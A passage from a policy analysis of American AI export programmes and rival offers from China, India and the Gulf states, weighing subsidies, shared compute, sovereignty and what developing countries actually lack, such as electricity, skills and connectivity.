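Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that governments should speed up permits and grid connections rather than spend scarce public money on energy subsidies or tax cuts for a lucrative industry. Computing equipment accounts for about 80% of the capital cost and sells for similar prices everywhere, so only a very large subsidy would change where companies build. Members of the coalition would also fast-track one another's investments, develop mineral supplies together and agree on standards for reporting AI incidents.

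The individual figures are tentative because much of the relevant data is confidential and Phillips-Robins and colleagues relied mainly on public sources. They put more trust in the trends. Their timelines leave out early planning and land permits. Their main scenario also excludes the war with Iran, and a prolonged conflict could push the UAE down to sixth. Demand matters more than any of these factors, since an extra 5% of revenue would raise a site's value by about 8.5%, more than twice the UAE's advantage over the United States.

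India is the only poorer country in the model. The advice against subsidies makes sense for Germany or Australia, where investors have money but slow approvals hold them back. It may not apply in Kenya, where lenders could reasonably doubt that enough customers would pay. Winter-Levy had called for cheaper export loans in the 2025 paper, and the two positions are compatible if rich host countries pay for their own projects and public finance goes to emerging markets.

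### How far $500 million would go

A May 2026 bill from Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Pete Ricketts would use a $500 million fund to subsidise allies' purchases of American technology. The bill is closer in kind to the Marshall Plan than anything in the exports programme, because American taxpayers would bear part of the cost.

The fund is far smaller than the Marshall Plan relative to the US economy. Phillips-Robins and colleagues equate $670 billion of technology spending with about 2% of US GDP, which implies a GDP of roughly $33.5 trillion. The fund would be about 0.0015% of that. The Marshall Plan cost about 1.1% of GDP a year, over 700 times as much, even if the fund spent all its money in a single year. The fund is also smaller than the $550 million that one American data centre would lose by opening a year late.

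A comparison with the cost of building such a site takes a few more steps:

1. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, ran about 100,000 chips on a little over 200 megawatts, so a 100-megawatt site would hold nearly 50,000.
2. If the "tens of billions" in the Qatar deal means at least $20 billion for 300,000 chips, each chip costs about $67,000 or more.
3. The chips for one site would then cost at least $3.3 billion.
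4. If these make up 80% of the capital cost, the whole site would cost upwards of $4 billion.

By this crude estimate, $500 million would pay for about an eighth of one medium-sized AI data centre. If the fund covered only 10% of each purchase, it could support $5 billion of sales, or roughly one such data centre. It could support more purchases of cheaper products such as software or cloud subscriptions, which might be worthwhile in a small country.

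### Sharing a cluster

Under other proposals, allies would own computing power jointly. A paper for the T7, the group of think tanks that advises the G7 countries, proposes a shared computing cluster. The Oxford Martin School, part of Oxford University, has published a blueprint for a multinational AI partnership.

Joint ownership would appeal to countries that worry about dependence, because members could decide together who uses the machines, somewhat as in the OEEC, and no single company could withdraw the service. Members would pay for the machines themselves, so this is more cooperation among fairly rich countries than aid. They would still need chips designed in the United States and made in Taiwan, which would leave them exposed to American export controls. Speed would also be a problem. The European Commission's plan for large shared computing sites drew 76 expressions of interest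 in June 2025, but according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues no construction had begun a year later. By comparison, OpenAI took thirteen months to switch on the first part of its site in Abilene.

### Customers or partners?

Chatham House, a London think tank, has criticised Washington for seeking customers rather than partners. ITIF, a Washington think tank, favoured including allied companies' chips, models and applications in the American package. Its *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* (2025) says allied governments were already asking how this could be done. The Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race* replies that allied companies can take part, citing a German cybersecurity company and a British cloud provider. At an AI summit in India in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser,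 offered to help other countries achieve "strategic autonomy".

The April rules partly support both sides. Allied companies can supply data tools, security and applications in any market, but they can take the lead in hardware or closed models only in their home markets. Chatham House seems to have the stronger argument, since countries most fear losing access to hardware and closed models.

That fear grew in June 2026, when the administration told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The two sides disagreed over whether Fable 5 was safe to release, and Anthropic withdrew it entirely. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said the decision showed officials no longer cared about the strategy behind the exports programme. An industry source expected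 foreign customers to hesitate if they thought Washington could disable an AI system they relied on. The political scientist Ian Bremmer raised the same worry in August.

Kerry saw a similar loss of trust as acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how American intelligence agencies collected foreign data. The Obama administration changed its rules, but the EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States. Kerry also reports that 46 countries are putting public money into about 135 "sovereign AI" projects. Many must have begun before the Anthropic dispute, so they are better evidence of an existing worry than of the damage from one decision.

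The White House defended the restriction as balancing innovation and national security. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist for technology companies, thought it might be a one-off but expected exporters to need a substitute ready in case the government blocked part of their package. The interruption was temporary, as Anthropic had released a successor, Fable 5.2, by November. A government also has good reason to hold back a model it believes is dangerous. But nobody outside Washington could have predicted this restriction, and a foreign hospital or ministry choosing a supplier still cannot tell what would trigger another.

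The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules on 16 November, the day it named the 33 consortia, as Johnson reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The main aim is to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires export licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where officials see a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file reports. A Brazilian company therefore needs one of these licences to buy chips that an American cloud company can bring into Brazil without one.

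## 2026: rival offers to the Global South and the evidence on what it needs

Brazil and Indonesia joined a new Chinese-led AI organisation in July 2026. In November, Washington tightened its chip rules for both and for other countries. Lu and Winter-Levy had wanted the United States to court five countries, including these two. China, India and the Gulf states now offer developing countries some form of help with AI, and none of them asks a country to give up its American suppliers.

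### China's offer

China sells and finances digital infrastructure abroad through the Digital Silk Road, the technology branch of its Belt and Road Initiative. The programme began with telecom networks and undersea cables. Since 2023 it has moved towards AI services, training and technical standards, according to *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road* by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council. Beijing sets broad priorities, but companies and local governments shape the projects and sometimes put the Digital Silk Road label on commercial deals they had already made, so any total for China's spending on the programme is doubtful. The Atlantic Council roughly estimates that Huawei, ZTE, SenseTime and similar companies have put tens to hundreds of millions of dollars into projects that include fibre-optic cables, surveillance cameras and AI for public services.

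Chinese companies increasingly sell several layers of the AI stack together, and state-owned banks can help finance the package. If Huawei builds a country's network, a Huawei data centre will probably be the easiest to connect to it, and applications designed for that data centre will probably be the easiest to run. A government that later wants to switch suppliers may have to replace several layers at once.

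The Hudson Institute, a conservative Washington think tank, calls China's offer a "tech trap". The charge has some force, but it applies equally to the five-layer packages of the American AI Exports Program. DFRLab raises more specific concerns that are harder to dismiss, including unclear collateral terms on loans, exports of surveillance systems with little oversight, and products poorly suited to local conditions. It also finds that governments are becoming more aware of the risks of long-term dependence. It advises democracies to compete with concrete offers of finance, infrastructure and training instead of opposing China in one international forum after another.

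China's AI models look much less like a trap. Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Moonshot's Kimi are open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run offline. China Economic Review's *Pick a side* (2026) describes Chinese companies as the current leaders in such models and suggests they may appeal particularly to countries with limited resources. A ministry that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the developer or its government later decides, which Anthropic's foreign customers could not do in June. But the ministry still needs computers to run the model, and China has few advanced chips to spare.

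### A new organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that they included ten African and twelve Asian countries, as well as Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba. The agreement describes an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation on AI and its governance, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). By November WAICO had 38 founding members, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported. China became the first country to ratify the agreement when its legislature approved it on 6 November, and its foreign ministry still spoke of bringing the organisation into operation.

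China does not appear to have announced a budget for WAICO. Its clearest pledge is 5,000 training and seminar places for developing countries over five years. *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (2026), a commentary published on a Chinese government website, cites these places as evidence that China offers more than soft power. It also mentions AI application centres that would serve members of regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. In September President Xi Jinping proposed an open-source AI community to the BRICS group of emerging economies, with cooperation on models and technical training, according to CKGSB Knowledge's *China’s AI push to the Global South* (2026).

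These are modest commitments. If a hundred countries shared the training places equally, each would get ten a year. The Marshall Plan's skills programme brought more people than that to the United States from far fewer countries, and in less time. But WAICO gives its members a forum on AI without the United States, and that may be what attracts some of them.

In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that would tell dozens of countries they could not belong to a US-led AI coalition if they also signed up to China's framework. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called this a gamble that was bound to fail. China Economic Review also suggested that an ultimatum might push potential partners towards China, and noted that Beijing was not known to have issued one. Lu and Winter-Levy had warned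 a year earlier that such a demand might leave the United States with only small partners.

### India and the Gulf states

India presented its offer at the AI summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. Its national AI programme aims to provide more than 38,000 GPUs as public infrastructure for researchers and start-ups. Saurabh Garg, a senior Indian official, led a working group with Kenya and Egypt on how other countries could share such resources. The group proposed Maitri (Hindi for "friendship"), a platform through which countries could share compute, data sets and open models. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026) records Garg describing the platform as voluntary and non-binding. Each country would choose the parts it wanted and adapt them to its own laws.

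Maitri therefore resembles the Marshall Plan in leaving the planning to its members, but it includes no pledge of money or hardware. India has little computing power to give away. Its 38,000 GPUs serve a country of more than 1.4 billion people, while Qatar, a much smaller country, may import nearly eight times as many newer chips under its deal with the United States.

Sharing computing power across borders also has practical limits. Shaun Seow, who heads an alliance of Asian philanthropies, told the same summit that a delay of 50 to 100 milliseconds made it impractical to share compute between India and Indonesia. That seems too pessimistic, because a delay that short matters for some real-time services but hardly for training a model or answering a question in a chatbot. Laws that require companies to process data inside the country are probably a bigger obstacle. Seow suggested instead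 that buyers combine their orders to negotiate lower prices from cloud companies, much as ITS Rio had proposed for chips.

The summit also produced the Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for copying successful uses of AI from one country to another. The Carnegie Endowment questioned whether countries would use it, given how many similar international schemes have been neglected.

The Gulf states have more money. In November 2025 the United Arab Emirates pledged $1 billion for AI projects in Africa, as much as the lower target for the UN's global AI fund. It has also developed Falcon, a family of downloadable models that includes versions for Arabic. But the largest Gulf data centres depend on American chips, and Washington's agreement with Qatar sets rules on who the customers can be. A country that rents computing power from the Gulf to avoid depending on the United States may therefore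 still depend on it.

Dhanani (2026), in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the expanding offers from China, India and the Gulf give developing countries new choices and make American leadership harder to maintain. A country with several suppliers can bargain over price and still has the others if one cuts it off. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement and takes both American and Chinese investment, although Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026) describes its position as "very precarious". A country can combine suppliers only as long as they tolerate it, which is why the State Department's draft letter matters so much to countries like Kazakhstan.

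### Is compute what poor countries lack?

Most of these offers, like most of the American ones, assume that developing countries need more computing power or better models. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* gives a different order of priorities, "adopt and adapt, then advance". Countries adopt AI by using existing tools, adapt it by adjusting those tools to local languages, laws and conditions, and advance it by building leading systems from scratch. The World Bank thinks every country needs to adopt and adapt AI, but only a few can afford to advance it.

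AI adoption depends on basics such as electricity, internet access and literacy, and more chips would not help schools much where these are lacking. In Sub-Saharan Africa in 2024, 32% of rural schools had no regular electricity and 68% had no consistent internet access, while 89% of ten-year-olds could not read and understand a simple text.

The World Bank also surveyed 3,813 businesses in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, and 392 in the United States. About a fifth of the small firms in the six developing countries used AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. The gap is narrow, but the survey covered only formally registered firms with at least five workers, and more than half of all workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries are self-employed. The gap is much wider among internet users. By April 2025 nearly 25% of those in high-income countries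 had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries.

Firms that did not use AI mainly blamed a lack of knowledge and high costs. Governments in developing countries named skills and internet connections as the main obstacles in front-line services, and data in back-office work. Neither group named compute as a main obstacle. This is reasonable evidence that compute isn't what holds back most users, but weaker evidence about developers. A shopkeeper using a foreign chatbot has no reason to notice a shortage of local GPUs, but someone adapting a model to Hausa or Quechua does. The World Bank lists affordable computing among the things countries need to adapt AI.

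Adaptation matters because imported tools often fail. An AI tool in Nigeria recommended far too many laboratory tests because it had learned medical norms from rich countries. A system that screened for a diabetic eye disease rejected more than 20% of the images nurses took, because the clinics' lighting differed from that in its training images.

### The case for small AI

The World Bank recommends what it calls small AI. Some of these tools use compact models that can run on a phone without a connection. Others use a large model in a distant data centre, which people can reach by text message or voice call from a basic phone. It gives several examples:

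| Tool | Purpose | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Nuru | Diagnoses crop disease on a phone, even offline | Better than agricultural advisers at diagnosing a diseased leaf |
| Cough Against TB, India | Screens for tuberculosis from the sound of a cough | Correctly flagged nine in ten people |
| PROMPTS, Kenya | Gives mothers health information through a chatbot | In a randomised trial across 40 facilities, mothers learned more and sought care more often |
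| Rori, Ghana | Teaches mathematics by text message | Nearly a year's extra learning from two half-hour sessions a week for eight months |

Rori cost about $5 per student. At that price, the $11 million each country might get from the smallest version of the UN fund would cover more than two million students. That is far more people than a few million dollars' worth of chips would likely reach directly.

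However, these are selected successes, and good evaluations are rare. Only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. Small AI also has some of the same requirements as larger systems, such as literacy. A child who cannot read will get little from a tutor that works by text message. In Kenya, an AI assistant on WhatsApp gave advice to small business owners, but it helped only those whose businesses were already doing well. These owners were better at choosing which advice to follow.

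### Nigeria's demand and its power supply

Economists would call the Kenyan result a problem of absorptive capacity, because the owners all got the same assistant but only some could put it to use. Whole countries can have the same problem, and Nigeria is a good example.

Shikoh Gitau, a Kenyan computer scientist, presented two indices at the New Delhi summit. One estimates how much computing power African countries need. The other assesses whether they are ready for investment in it, based on factors such as electricity, skilled people and governance. Nigeria came first on need because it has many internet users and strong online commerce, but its power supply and institutions weakened its readiness. Gitau called this the "Nigerian paradox".

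A large data centre would at first make the problem worse. Nigeria's grid usually delivers four to five gigawatts to well over 200 million people. A 100-megawatt site, the size in Carnegie's financial model, would take about 2% of that or need its own power station. It would also need engineers to maintain it and enough paying customers to keep it busy. Without them, it would become what Martin Tisné, founder of the public-interest AI organisation Current AI, described at the summit as a "white elephant".

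Nigeria could absorb a smaller amount of compute much sooner. Gitau put the need of the whole of Africa at 2.5 million GPU-hours a year, of which it had access to only about 5%. The number sounds large, but it is easy to convert:

1. One GPU running all year provides 24 × 365 = 8,760 hours.
2. Dividing 2.5 million by 8,760 gives about 285 GPUs.
3. If the machines stood idle half the time, Africa would need about 570.
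4. At an assumed rent of $4 an hour, 2.5 million hours would cost $10 million a year.

India's planned public pool could meet the need Gitau estimates with less than 1% of its capacity. Her estimate presumably covers researchers and young companies that could use the machines now, because a continent of about 1.5 billion people would need far more if AI became part of everyday life. But if the estimate is roughly right for that group, the immediate shortage is cheap to fix. Gitau was already negotiating for 1.5 million hours through a UN Development Programme partnership with Italy.

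Compute is therefore unlikely to be the main constraint in the poorest countries, which first need electricity, schooling and internet connections. It is a more serious constraint in countries such as India and Brazil, which have many capable developers but too few chips for them.

### Who can afford to build?

Even countries that could use large data centres may be unable to pay for them. In November 2026, the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* argued that high public debt leaves governments little room for expensive AI industrial policy, and that governments often measure the full cost of these policies badly. The paper suggested that they concentrate on adoption instead, by improving governance and making it easier for businesses to use AI productively.

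Tax breaks can make the cost harder to see. India has offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they serve customers from Indian data centres. The government spends nothing at first but gives up revenue for two decades, and other countries may feel they have to match the offer.

Debt also makes it important whether foreign help comes as loans or grants. A poor country that borrows to import chips owes dollars or other foreign currency, while many of its new customers pay in local money. Europe had much the same difficulty over repayment in 1948. Chips also lose value within a few years, perhaps before the country has repaid the loan. American export finance and Chinese lending both raise this problem. For heavily indebted countries, small grants may be worth more than much larger loans.

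The objection to this advice is that it sounds like telling poor countries to wait. Adopting AI will not give them influence over how it develops, and the chance to adapt other people's models may not last. The World Bank reports that the share of notable new models that are open has declined steadily since 2020.

### Own it or rent it?

A column in Pakistan's Express Tribune presented the choice as whether to own AI or rent it. Renting is cheaper at first, but the supplier can raise its prices once the country has built its services around the product. It can also change what the model will do or withdraw it altogether, and the supplier's government can order a cut-off, as Washington did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. A hospital that relied on such a model would need a replacement immediately, sooner than the country could build a data centre.

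Garg said that most of the countries his working group consulted wanted agency in AI as well as access to it. Their argument holds even if local compute costs more than the alternatives. A country might reasonably pay extra for a machine it controls, just as many countries keep grain reserves that cost more than buying on the world market.

But owning a data centre gives a government less control than it appears to, because the government still needs foreign approval to buy the advanced chips needed to expand or renew it. Data centres also compete for scarce local resources. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* reports that they are among the fastest-growing industrial users of water in India and compete with farms for water in Brazil. Vilas Dhar, who heads a foundation that funds public-interest AI, asked in New Delhi whether developing countries should put compute ahead of basic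 needs such as energy for their people.

In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) concludes from the experience of India and the UAE that full sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, but that they need not depend on the United States or China. This seems right, and it suggests protecting the services a country most needs. A tax office or hospital system could keep a downloaded model on local machines as a backup, even if it normally used a better one from abroad. Contracts could let the government take its data to another supplier. For Nigeria, a few hundred chips with reliable power and agreements with two or three competing cloud companies would probably buy more independence for the money than one very large data centre.
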